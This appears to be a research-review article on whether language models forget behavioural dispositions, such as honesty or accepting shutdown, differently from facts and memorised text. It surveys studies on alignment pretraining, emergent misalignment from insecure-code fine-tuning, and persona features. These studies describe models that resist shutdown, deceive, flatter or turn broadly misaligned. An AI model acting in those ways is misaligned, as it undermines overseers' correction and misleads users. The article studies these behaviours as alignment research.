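# Whether language models forget behavioral dispositions differently from facts and memorized text

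## What is being compared, and what counts as forgetting

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts a single set of numerical weights, so new data can damage what the model learned earlier by changing the weights that store it. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks since the late 1980s, mostly for things that have a right answer, such as the category of an image or the capital of a country.

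Language models also learn behavioral dispositions, such as a tendency to be honest or to flatter, and to accept correction or resist it. Some of these dispositions come from text the model trained on long before developers made it into an assistant. Whether they fade the way rare facts do matters in practice as well as in theory, because some developers now add documents about well-behaved AI systems to early training, and that effort is wasted if the rest of training erases the effect.

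### The stages of training

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) documents one complete training pipeline. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the team's largest model learned to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Midtraining continued this on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. The team used reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model's own outputs according to a score, to train five specialist copies, then merged their weights. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example prompts and responses, came last, though many other developers put it first.

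The boundaries between training stages are not sharp. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. The K2 Team included records of AI agents at work in its midtraining data, so the model was trained on examples of assistant conduct well before post-training.

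A model can memorize a passage of text in any stage that trains on raw documents, though it usually needs to see the passage repeatedly. It can learn a fact from any document that states it, and also from questions and answers in SFT. It can learn dispositions in the most ways. Ordinary web text often discusses how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a blocklist run over a pretraining corpus flagged 9.3% of the data for discussing AI or sinister non-human minds. Such text helps set what the paper calls the alignment prior, meaning how likely a model is, before post-training, to act well or badly when cast as an AI assistant. Developers can also add synthetic documents (machine-written texts made to teach a fact, rule or tendency) in pretraining or midtraining, demonstrate conduct in SFT, and reward it in RL. RL can make a behavior more frequent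 if the model already produces it sometimes, but it is a poor way to teach a birthplace the model would never guess, and a hopeless way to teach a licence word for word.

### A birthplace, a licence and a habit

One example of a fact is that Dora Sloan was born in Phoenix, Arizona. She is a made-up person from the templated biographies that *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted into pretraining data. A model has learned the fact if it can correctly answer questions about her birthplace in wordings it has not seen.

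Verbatim memorization is the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. A common software licence is a good example, because code repositories contain countless identical copies of it. A model that can explain the licence's terms correctly but cannot reproduce its text knows the facts without having memorized the passage. The two also differ in practice. An 8-billion-parameter model that Wei and colleagues trained on varied paraphrases of the biographies was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than a model trained on exact copies, at least at high repetition.

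A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as an AI's habit of accepting shutdown. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes propensities, which are what a system tends to do, from capabilities, which are what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more of a capability always improves performance, while either too much or too little of a propensity can harm it. For example, a reckless AI fails, and so does one so averse to risk that it never acts. Researchers therefore measure a disposition by how often the behavior occurs, without an answer key. A model that can recite every argument for and against accepting shutdown may still either accept it or not.

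### Decay, overwriting and suppression

Decay is forgetting that happens during later training on unrelated data. For example, a model might forget Dora Sloan's birthplace while training on chemistry papers. Overwriting is forgetting caused by later data that contradict what the model learned, such as documents that list her birthplace as Denver, or demonstrations of an assistant avoiding shutdown when the model had learned to accept it. To distinguish the two, researchers can train two copies of the same checkpoint for the same length, and include the contradictory data for only one. Forgetting in the copy trained without that data is decay, and any additional forgetting in the other copy is overwriting.

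Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, ran this comparison in an invented shipping world, where an AI clerk assigns trade runs to crews. They midtrained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a rulebook, the Charter, regardless of cost. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the Charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples favored neither motive. On test cases where the Charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored the cheaper crew over the Charter's, the rate was 13%. The amount of fine-tuning was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

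Suppression means that a behavior disappears while a measurable trace of it stays in the model. Unlike the other categories, it is defined by what remains, whatever the cause, and either kind of later data can produce it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, gave the phenomenon its usual name, spurious forgetting, after finding that drops in performance often came from disturbed task alignment rather than lost knowledge.

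Some observations can reveal that a model still holds a fact it fails to recall. One is that the fact remains more probable than it was before training. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) examined invented facts on which a model now failed every question. Statements of those facts still kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained from training. Another is that recall recovers without re-exposure to the fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) taught a small model the hometowns and employers of invented people, then trained it only on new people. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered, and then eroded slowly, although nothing about the new people contradicted the old facts. A single measurement at the lowest point would have shown severe decay and missed the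 recovery.

The remaining test is to intervene on the model directly. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift that moved the internal representations of all the old facts in a common direction. The shift hid the facts but mostly preserved their positions relative to one another. Subtracting it removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In a larger pretrained model, with real products as the new facts, recall never returned by itself, but deleting one direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts. So when a model doesn't recover a fact by itself, that is only weak evidence that the fact was erased.

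It is less clear what would count as a trace of a disposition. After training on the 2% of contrary examples, the model of Baines and colleagues still passed quizzes on the Charter and said it preferred rules over profit about as often as before. These results show that the model kept its knowledge and self-description, but not that it kept an underlying tendency to choose the Charter's crew. A remaining bias toward that crew in its choices, or unusually fast relearning, would be better evidence.

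### Why the scores do not line up

Whether a text passage counts as forgotten can depend on which of two common measures a study uses. Exact match tests whether the model continues the passage word for word. Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true text, usually averaged over its length, and it detects much smaller changes. Wei and colleagues found that when Wikipedia passages were inserted four times, a log-probability measure distinguished one of their models from an otherwise identical model trained without the insertions. Exact match showed no difference until the passages were inserted 16 times.

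Memory for facts is measured by accuracy on questions about them, which depends on how the answers are graded. O'Neill and colleagues grade both strictly, accepting only the exact conclusion the question asked for, and leniently, accepting any answer that contains the fact. Under lenient grading, the usable scale ran from 4%, the score of the original model, which had never trained on the facts, to 91%, the score of the same model with the fact in its prompt.

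Researchers measure a disposition by how often a model makes a particular kind of choice. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 scenarios about topics such as deception, power and self-preservation, each with one aligned and one misaligned action, and counted how often a model picked the misaligned one.

To compare losses across these scales one needs a common quantity. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, use the share of the original gain that remains:

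$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log-probability before the model trained on the fact, $\ell_{\text{peak}}$ is its peak just after that training, and $\ell(t)$ is its value after $t$ further steps. A retention of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it. The same fraction can be computed from accuracies or choice rates.

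Suppose a model's exact-match score on memorized text falls from 90% to 45%. The chance level is practically zero, so retention is 50%. That figure overstates the change inside the model, because small changes in per-token accuracy compound over a passage. A model reproduces a 50-token passage in full about 90% of the time if it has a 99.8% chance of getting each token right, and about 45% of the time if that chance is 98.4%.

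If the score is accuracy on four-option questions about facts, lucky guesses inflate both numbers. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. With raw accuracy $a$, the share it truly knows is

$$a_{\text{true}}=\frac{k\,a-1}{k-1}$$

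This formula converts 90% to 87% and 45% to 27%, so retention is about 31%. Harmon and colleagues stress that averages can also hide forgetting, because a newly learned fact can offset a lost one in the total, even though knowing one president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore count the individual questions that change from right to wrong.

If the score is the rate of choosing one of two actions, 45% is slightly below chance, and the same correction would put retention at zero. But the correction makes little sense here, because there is no right answer. A rate near 50% might mean that the model is indifferent, that it tends to pick whichever option comes first, or that it reliably accepts shutdown in half the situations and reliably refuses in the rest. Tice and colleagues control for option order by running every question in both orders. The third possibility is harder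 to rule out, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticize single aggregate rates because they depend on which situations the test includes.

The proper baseline for a disposition is the behavior of an untreated control model that goes through the same training without the documents under study. The unmodified model of Tice and colleagues chose the misaligned action in 45% of one set of scenarios, and another model could start at almost any rate. If a control accepts shutdown 20% of the time, a treated model that has dropped from 90% to 45% retains 36% of its gain. If the control accepts it 55% of the time, the treated model has lost its whole gain and fallen below the baseline.

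The control must also go through the later training, because that training changes the baseline. Baines and colleagues report an almost exact example of the fall from 90% to 45%. Besides the Charter model, they midtrained one model on documents about profit-seeking clerks and a control on unrelated text. The table shows how often each model chose the crew that fits the motive named on the left.

| Motive in midtraining | Later fine-tuning | Treated model | Control | Gap |
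|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Neutral | 90% | 37% | 53 points |
| Charter | 2% contrary | 13% | 5% | 8 points |
| Profit | Neutral | 92% | 55% | 37 points |
| Profit | 2% contrary | 46% | 9% | 37 points |

The profit model's rate halved, but its lead over the control did not change. Without the control, it would have looked as if half the disposition had been lost. Each figure comes from a single training run, and this was the only model in the study that clearly resisted the contrary examples. In the Charter rows, the gap fell from 53 percentage points to 8, a retention of 15%. The same four rates give a retention of 38% in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of one choice to all others), because the same percentage-point gap is larger in log-odds near 0% than near 50%. Both figures are correct, so comparisons of retention between dispositions and facts need to state the scale.

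Tests of memorized text and facts also need controls, because a model can give the right answer without having seen the material. It may complete a sentence because the sentence is predictable, or guess Phoenix because the name in the question sounds American. Hardly any existing model could serve as a control for a famous licence, since nearly all of them have trained on it. In careful experiments, researchers therefore add obscure or invented material to the training data and train an otherwise identical model without it.

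### Two expectations and a confound

Dispositions should plausibly outlast facts and memorized passages. A model may learn a person's birthplace from only a handful of documents, with nothing else in the corpus to reinforce it. But thousands of documents that have only the conduct they depict in common can push a model towards accepting shutdown, so forgetting what any one of them contributed should have little effect. Later training text may also reinforce the tendency if it continues to describe cooperative machines.

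Dispositions may be fragile because so much of later training affects them. Almost no later document is relevant to Dora Sloan, whereas nearly every post-training example shows an assistant behaving in some way, and some will show the wrong behavior. Changing a disposition may also take little training, because the model can already perform both actions and a small update can change which one it performs.

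These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because the argument for durability is mainly about decay and the argument for fragility is mainly about overwriting. A tendency could well decay slowly and still be overwritten quickly.

The existing experiments are a poor basis for comparing dispositions with facts and memorized text, because the amount of exposure differs enormously. Chang and colleagues showed a model each passage of invented facts once or ten times. O'Neill and colleagues used at most 24 examples per fact, and Wei and colleagues at most 256 copies of a text. Tice and colleagues generated an average of about 2,800 documents for each scenario in which they trained a model to behave well. If the disposition lasts longer, that may be because it is a disposition or because the model saw ten or a hundred times as many examples. The examples also differ in variety, since experiments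 that insert facts or passages often repeat identical text, while synthetic documents about conduct range from news reports to science fiction. It is also unclear how to count exposures to a disposition, because a story about an AI that declines to seize power may also make the model more likely to accept shutdown.

A fair test would present facts, passages and dispositions the same number of times, with equal variety, and at the same point in training. Baines and colleagues come closer to this than most, because they used the same documents to teach their model both what the Charter contains and the habit of following it. After later fine-tuning, the model kept the knowledge but lost most of the habit. However, the fine-tuning included examples that contradicted the habit and none that misstated what the Charter contains, so it did not test the two equally.

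## Why broad tendencies might last longer, and why they might be overwritten

Even if a network stored facts and dispositions in the same way, they could fade at different speeds, because training examples of each appear at different rates and times. The number and timing of these examples may explain much of any difference in forgetting.

### Counting exposures

The following calculation is illustrative, and its constants come from no experiment. Training lasts 100,000 steps. Each exposure to a lesson adds one unit of strength, which fades to

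$$s(a)=\left(1+\frac{a}{1000}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $a$ is the age of the exposure in steps. The strengths of separate exposures add up, and exposures to the opposite lesson count as negative.

| Exposures to the lesson | Strength at the end |
|---|---|
| One, 99,000 steps before the end | 0.1 |
| One every 100 steps, throughout | 181 |
| One every 100 steps, first tenth only | 10 |
| One every 100 steps, last tenth only | 46 |

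A fact that appeared once near the start of training has almost gone by the end. A tendency that appeared every 100 steps is about 1,800 times as strong, because later documents keep renewing it. This renewal matters more than the early start. If the same documents stop after the first tenth of training, the tendency ends at a strength of 10 instead of 181.

It also takes few contrary examples to cancel what remains of the early lesson. At the same density as the originals, contrary examples in the last tenth of training would have a combined strength of 46 against it, so about a fifth of that density is enough, or about 22 late examples for every 100 early ones. A lesson that continued through the first nine-tenths of training would still have a strength of 135, and to cancel it, the contrary examples would have to come almost three times as often as the originals did.

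This calculation applies equally to facts and dispositions. Depending on exposure and timing alone, a tendency can outlast every fact around it or be reversed by a little data late in training. A claim that dispositions are especially durable or fragile therefore needs evidence of an effect beyond exposure and timing.

Spacing can also distort the usual measure of retention. The early lesson has a strength of 46 at the end of the first tenth and 10 at the finish, a retention of 22%. A single exposure at the end of the first tenth retains about 10%. The repeated lesson looks twice as durable only because most of its exposures had already gone through their fastest fading when measurement began.

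The result depends heavily on the shape of the forgetting curve. Here, the early lesson loses half its strength in 3,000 steps and then fades much more slowly. If its strength instead halved every 3,000 steps, almost none of the lesson would be left to overwrite by the end. Researchers have measured forgetting curves for text and facts, so they can use data to settle which shape is right.

### Different documents, one direction

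The calculation treats a hundred documents about cooperative machines as a hundred copies of one example. Real documents may have only the cooperative behavior in common, and training on that behavior in many different documents could make the tendency last longer than training on copies would.

Suppose each of 10,000 documents moves the model one unit toward cooperation and ten units in some direction of its own. The movements toward cooperation add up to 10,000 units. The others point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of documents and comes to about 1,000 units. The model can therefore lose most of what was particular to each document and still keep the tendency. Later text on unrelated subjects should also weaken the tendency very little, because some of it moves the model toward cooperation and some moves it away.

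This works only if the documents all push in the same direction. A model might learn that machines in short stories accept shutdown, yet be no more likely to accept it itself while running someone's servers. It would then have learned several narrower tendencies, each supported by fewer documents.

If documents all show the opposite conduct, their effects add up just as efficiently. Redundancy therefore protects a disposition against decay but not against overwriting.

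### Does the larger body of data win?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, turned the intuition that a larger body of data wins into a theorem. They begin with the equivalence of prediction and compression. An ideal code needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a text to which a model assigns probability $p$, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. They then consider a model that compresses three datasets: a large one, $D_1$, which stands for pretraining; a smaller one, $D_2$, which stands for alignment training; and a very small one, $D_3$, which stands for later fine-tuning. The theorem states that

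$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\gg 1,\quad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}\ll 1$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is a normalized compression rate on dataset $i$, and $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a little fine-tuning changes the compression of the alignment data about a thousand times as much as that of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one. They call this property elasticity and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution. Rebound is the model's return toward that distribution, which is faster the further alignment training has moved it.

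The proof needs strong assumptions. It represents each dataset as a tree of binary tokens, and a finite model can capture only the top layers. It also assumes that text probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution in every dataset and are independent between datasets. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation. A bigger problem for the present question is that the model compresses all three datasets jointly, so the equation would be the same if the model had trained on $D_3$ first. Forgetting depends on training order, so the theorem can only be an analogy for it.

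The direction of the effect is doubtful too. The paper treats a rising normalized rate as worse compression, but it defines that rate as a constant minus the ordinary compression rate, so a rise means better compression. The derivation for $D_1$ also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. With that term restored, a little unrelated data makes the large dataset, $D_1$, compress slightly worse and the small one, $D_2$, slightly better. This is because a model dominated by $D_1$ predicts $D_2$ badly to begin with, and unrelated data helps by spreading the model's probabilities more evenly. The factor of $k$ remains, but the conclusion that alignment training suffers most does not follow.

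The experiments are therefore the better evidence. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on general instructions, truthful answers or safe dialogue, and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward). Training backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied widely. Between the first and third checkpoints of Llama2-7B, the losses were 0.167 backward and 0.235 forward for general instructions, but 0.285 and 0.288 for safe dialogue. The lower loss could reflect a pull toward pretraining, but the answers of a less trained checkpoint may also simply be easier to predict.

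In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive examples started out better, dropped faster after a few negative ones, and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which was steeper in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. Counting exposures can't explain why models with more positive examples ended up worse, because in the calculation above more early examples always leave more strength at the end.

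None of this is specific to dispositions. The theorem refers only to the sizes of datasets, and the experiments include no comparison with facts. When Ji and colleagues reversed the film-review experiment, with negative reviews first and positive ones afterward, the models rebounded in the same way, so the effect doesn't favor bad conduct. If elasticity is real, it predicts that honesty will be hard to shift if it was learned from a large part of the pretraining corpus, and easy to shift if it was learned from a few thousand SFT examples. A fact taught in those few thousand examples should also be easy to shift.

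### The same data, seen earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if a model sees a small dataset during pretraining or afterward, or whether only the amount of data matters. They pretrained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on about 10 and 20 billion tokens, mostly general web text. They then post-trained the models on music text or on FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on chemistry text or on whichever of the music and FLAN datasets it had not been post-trained on. For some models, they had also mixed part or all of the post-training data into pretraining, for at most one pass. They measured retention by the loss on held-out text of the same kind as the post-training data.

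In one set of experiments, Feng and colleagues trained the smaller models on music and then on chemistry. They continued the music training until it stopped helping, so all the models were about equally good at music when it ended. After the chemistry training, the models that had seen more music during pretraining were clearly better at music.

Those models had also seen more music in total. To control for this, Feng and colleagues trained each model exactly once on a music dataset of 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, dividing the data between pretraining and post-training in different proportions. The more of the data a model saw in pretraining, the worse it was at music right after post-training, but the better it was at music after later training on chemistry. Feng and colleagues concluded from this tradeoff that the best split lies between the extremes.

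The matched result is hard to explain by counting exposures. In the toy calculation, moving an exposure earlier always reduces how much of it remains at the end, but in the matched comparison it increased how much remained. How a model learns something evidently affects how long the model retains it, apart from how often and how recently the model saw it.

The results show no consistent difference between instruction data and music, although instruction data might be expected to behave more like a disposition because it changes how the model responds across many subjects. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved the tradeoff between keeping the old material and learning the new in all four combinations of datasets, two of which used FLAN for post-training. At 1 billion parameters, it helped with music and with Tulu-3-SFT, a newer instruction dataset that covers chat, mathematics,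 code and safety, but brought no noticeable gain in that tradeoff with FLAN. Because the benefit remained for one instruction dataset at the larger scale, its loss with FLAN may be due more to FLAN itself than to instruction data in general.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the pattern in an existing 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2. They fine-tuned its SFT version on chemistry, then checked 50,000 examples from its SFT data. Predictions worsened less on examples that the pretrained model had already predicted well. Among examples that the SFT model predicted equally well, the drop was about a quarter as large for those the pretrained model had predicted well as for those it had predicted poorly. This is a correlation, since nobody varied what OLMo-2 had seen in pretraining, but it is consistent with the pattern.

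During post-training, mixing in a little general text (replay) and randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) also improved retention in the small models. In the larger models, dropout still helped, while replay mostly protected general abilities.

All these results measure loss on text, not how often a model behaves a certain way. A model can predict the reference answers in a safety dataset almost as well as before and still choose differently when it acts. The fine-tuning data was also unrelated to what the model had learned, as chemistry papers are to music, so the study tests decay rather than overwriting by contradictory data.

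### Features that later training leaves alone

Feng and colleagues' explanation shows why that last limitation matters. They analyze a two-layer linear network, which multiplies an input $x$ by two weight matrices to give $W_1W_2x$. The network learns three tasks in turn, which represent pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning. Each task has a correct linear map. The maps share a set of features and differ only in how strong they make each one.

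Some features have the same strength in every task. Others are inconsistent, meaning that their strength differs between tasks. Specialized features matter only for the post-training task, because the inputs of the other two tasks do not vary along them. In language, these might correspond to patterns that occur only in musical notation.

Networks of this kind learn strong features first and leave weak ones near zero. Ordinary pretraining gives specialized features no signal, so the network does not learn them. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the post-training task, where these features have strength $\beta$, their effective strength during pretraining becomes $\alpha\beta$, which may be enough for the network to learn them.

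During post-training, each feature changes in proportion to its current strength, so a feature at zero stays at zero. A network without early exposure must therefore fit the new task by altering inconsistent features, which the other tasks also use, while a network with early exposure can use specialized features.

In the last stage, the update to each feature depends on how much the new inputs vary along it. The new inputs do not vary along specialized features, so those features do not change, while the inconsistent features change to fit the new task. In the idealized case, the network with early exposure forgets nothing.

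The formal proof relies on two conditions that can't both hold. It requires specialized features to be strong enough in the mixed data to outrank the inconsistent ones, but it also assumes that the specialized features are less than half as strong as the difference between tasks on the inconsistent features. The analysis is still a useful picture of a mechanism, and its last stage, which matters most here, does not depend on these conditions.

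That last stage protects only what later data does not involve. Training on chemistry text could plausibly leave some musical features unchanged, but training on thousands of examples of an assistant answering people is much less likely to leave unchanged the features that govern how it answers. Seeing honest conduct early may build features for honesty, but later training on assistant conduct will keep using those features and may change them.

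### One birthplace, one cue

A small training step on one example, $x$, changes the loss on another example, $x'$, by approximately

$$\Delta L(x')\approx-\eta\,\nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla L(x')$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change. The product is large when the two examples depend on the same weights in similar ways, and its sign determines whether training on one helps or harms the other.

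A question about Dora Sloan contains a distinctive cue, her name, so the product should be close to zero for most later text, and positive as often as negative. People also rarely contradict an obscure fact.

A disposition has no such private cue, because any two examples in which an assistant answers a request share a format, a role and probably much of the processing behind the answer. Training a model to flatter people about their poems may therefore also make it flatter them about their business plans. A dataset that rewards agreeable answers can teach flattery, and so work against honesty, even if nobody intended it to.

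Work on spurious forgetting partly fits this picture. Zheng and colleagues found that the first optimization steps on a new task can disrupt the model's alignment to earlier tasks, meaning its readiness to apply what it knows in the expected way. Freezing the bottom layers considerably reduced forgetting in four continual-learning settings. Palit and colleagues, reviewing such work, note that brief training on a few old examples can restore the lost performance. But losing the habit of answering in a certain format is very different from losing honesty, and neither study measured a disposition.

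Training on documents about bad conduct also does not necessarily make a model behave worse. Some evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced internal features that drive this behavior to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, although fine-tuning on synthetic instructions and responses made from the same content did.

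If that result holds generally, later data threatens a disposition mainly when it shows the assistant itself acting. Training on a novel about a treacherous robot late in pretraining may do little damage. By the same reasoning, it is less clear that stories about well-behaved robots do much good, although such stories are usually used in far larger quantities than the data in a fine-tuning experiment.

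### Choosing a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, gives the most developed account of why behavior might change so quickly. It proposes that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the assistant behaves.

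The formal statement in *The persona selection model* is Bayesian in spirit. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, perhaps, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence. If the model trains on response $y$ to input $x$, hypotheses under which the Assistant would respond that way gain weight and the others lose it. For two hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, exact Bayesian updating on examples $D$ would give

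$$\log\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,h_1)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,h_2)}$$

This does predict fast switching. Suppose that after pretraining an honest Assistant is 1,000 times as probable as a dishonest one, and that a dishonest Assistant would be four times as likely as an honest one to produce each new example. Five examples bring the odds to about even, since $4^5=1{,}024$, and a few more reverse them. Real training does not update this cleanly, so the numbers only illustrate the logic.

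A large pretraining corpus would not necessarily slow the switch. Stories and news reports about many different characters teach a language model how common honest characters are, but each one does not add evidence that *this* Assistant is honest. If the proportion of honest characters stays the same, doubling the number of documents need not change the starting odds. A few highly informative examples could therefore override an alignment prior learned from billions of tokens. Marks and colleagues do not make this calculation, though; it is an inference from their model.

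The account also implies that the meaning of training examples matters more than their wording or number. Marks and colleagues cite inoculation prompting as support. Training a model to write insecure code for unsuspecting users can make it broadly misaligned, but training it on the same code in response to prompts that explicitly ask for insecure code does not. The code suggests a malicious or careless character only when the user didn't ask for it to be insecure.

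If training selects among personas, it should suppress the rejected ones rather than erase them, and a disposition that disappeared quickly should come back quickly when the evidence changes. The best-known evidence for this view comes from Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, and then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. Training it instead on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5%.

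Wang and colleagues also found an internal feature that corresponds to a toxic persona. In pretraining text, it responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These results are consistent with fine-tuning having strengthened a character that the model had already learned.

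However, on a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behavior had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model that recovered through health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that recovered through secure code. If recovery were a single switch between two characters, all these behaviors would have returned to their original levels together.

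Later work casts doubt on how quickly models return to aligned behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on alternating rounds of harmful and sound financial advice. The model appeared to recover within 40 sound examples and then stayed aligned through a second round of harmful ones, so the recovery looked permanent. But the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again. Wang and colleagues used different data and a different model, so this does not refute their result, but it shows that a difference in style can easily be mistaken for a change in disposition.

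The mechanism may also depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how much the weights can change, drew on the misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. When they steered the model away from the persona during full fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a simple persona account would predict a fall.

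Marks and colleagues consider the strict view that fine-tuning only reweights what a model already predicts somewhat too strong for the evidence. They also leave open whether the Assistant persona explains all of an assistant's behavior, and they do not claim that the persona is one coherent character in every situation. A model could therefore be reliably honest in conversation but less so as a coding agent, and either tendency could change without the other.

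The persona account helps explain why experiments disagree about how much contrary data it takes to change a disposition. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions and saw misalignment when 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. In the invented shipping world of Baines and colleagues, 2% was enough to turn most choices away from the Charter. Correct health advice is evidence of a good assistant, so the bad examples had to outweigh it, whereas the other 98% of the shipping examples fitted either motive and did not counteract the contrary 2%. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

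## How quickly memorized text fades

The forgetting curve in the toy calculation was an assumption. A real forgetting curve is easiest to measure with memorized text, because researchers can score a model against a passage's fixed wording and choose exactly when the model sees it.

The usual experiment starts with passages that appear nowhere in the training data. Researchers insert them at chosen steps, then continue ordinary training without them. They score the passages at each saved checkpoint and compare the results with those of a control model that never trained on them. Removing stray copies is as important as having the control, because if a passage also appears on a web page in the training data, the model trains on it at unrecorded times and forgetting looks slower than it is.

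### Early measurements

Two groups measured such curves for language models in 2022. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and, at one point during training, showed them a batch of held-out text. They then measured how often a model's top guess for the next token in that text was correct. This accuracy fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, toward a level they call the forgetting baseline. Larger models had higher baselines. Showing a small model the batch several times in a row raised its baseline slightly, but repeats spaced out over training hardly changed it.

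*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) examines how soon an outsider can no longer tell that a model trained on an example. The researchers planted 1 to 100 copies of random token strings in a single training batch of a 110-million-parameter language model. They measured exposure, which is how far the model narrows the search for a planted string among similar candidates. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed. In the language model, exposure reached about 2 and fell back to 1, the level of random guessing, within 10,000 steps. In a speech recognition model trained on 20 copies of each string, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps and took another 40,000 to reach about 2. Strings with more copies started with higher exposure and took longer to fade.

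A training example can become undetectable while still having some effect on the model's weights. When Jagielski and colleagues replayed the training of a small image classifier with the same data in the same order, they could still tell almost every time whether it had trained on a given example, even after dozens of further passes through the data. As training continues, the example's effect becomes harder to distinguish from the random differences between training runs.

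### Hubble: early and late insertion

Wei and colleagues applied this method to full pretraining runs in their Hubble suite. Its eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination has a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose data also contained planted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, and they removed 7,540 ordinary documents that overlapped with the planted text.

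To study timing, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Each model saw the planted texts during only one half or one quarter of training. They scored a checkpoint every 2,000 updates, out of 48,000 in total, on texts with 256 copies. In all four models that saw the texts during only one quarter of training, the scores rose while copies were still appearing, peaked once the last copy had appeared, and then fell.

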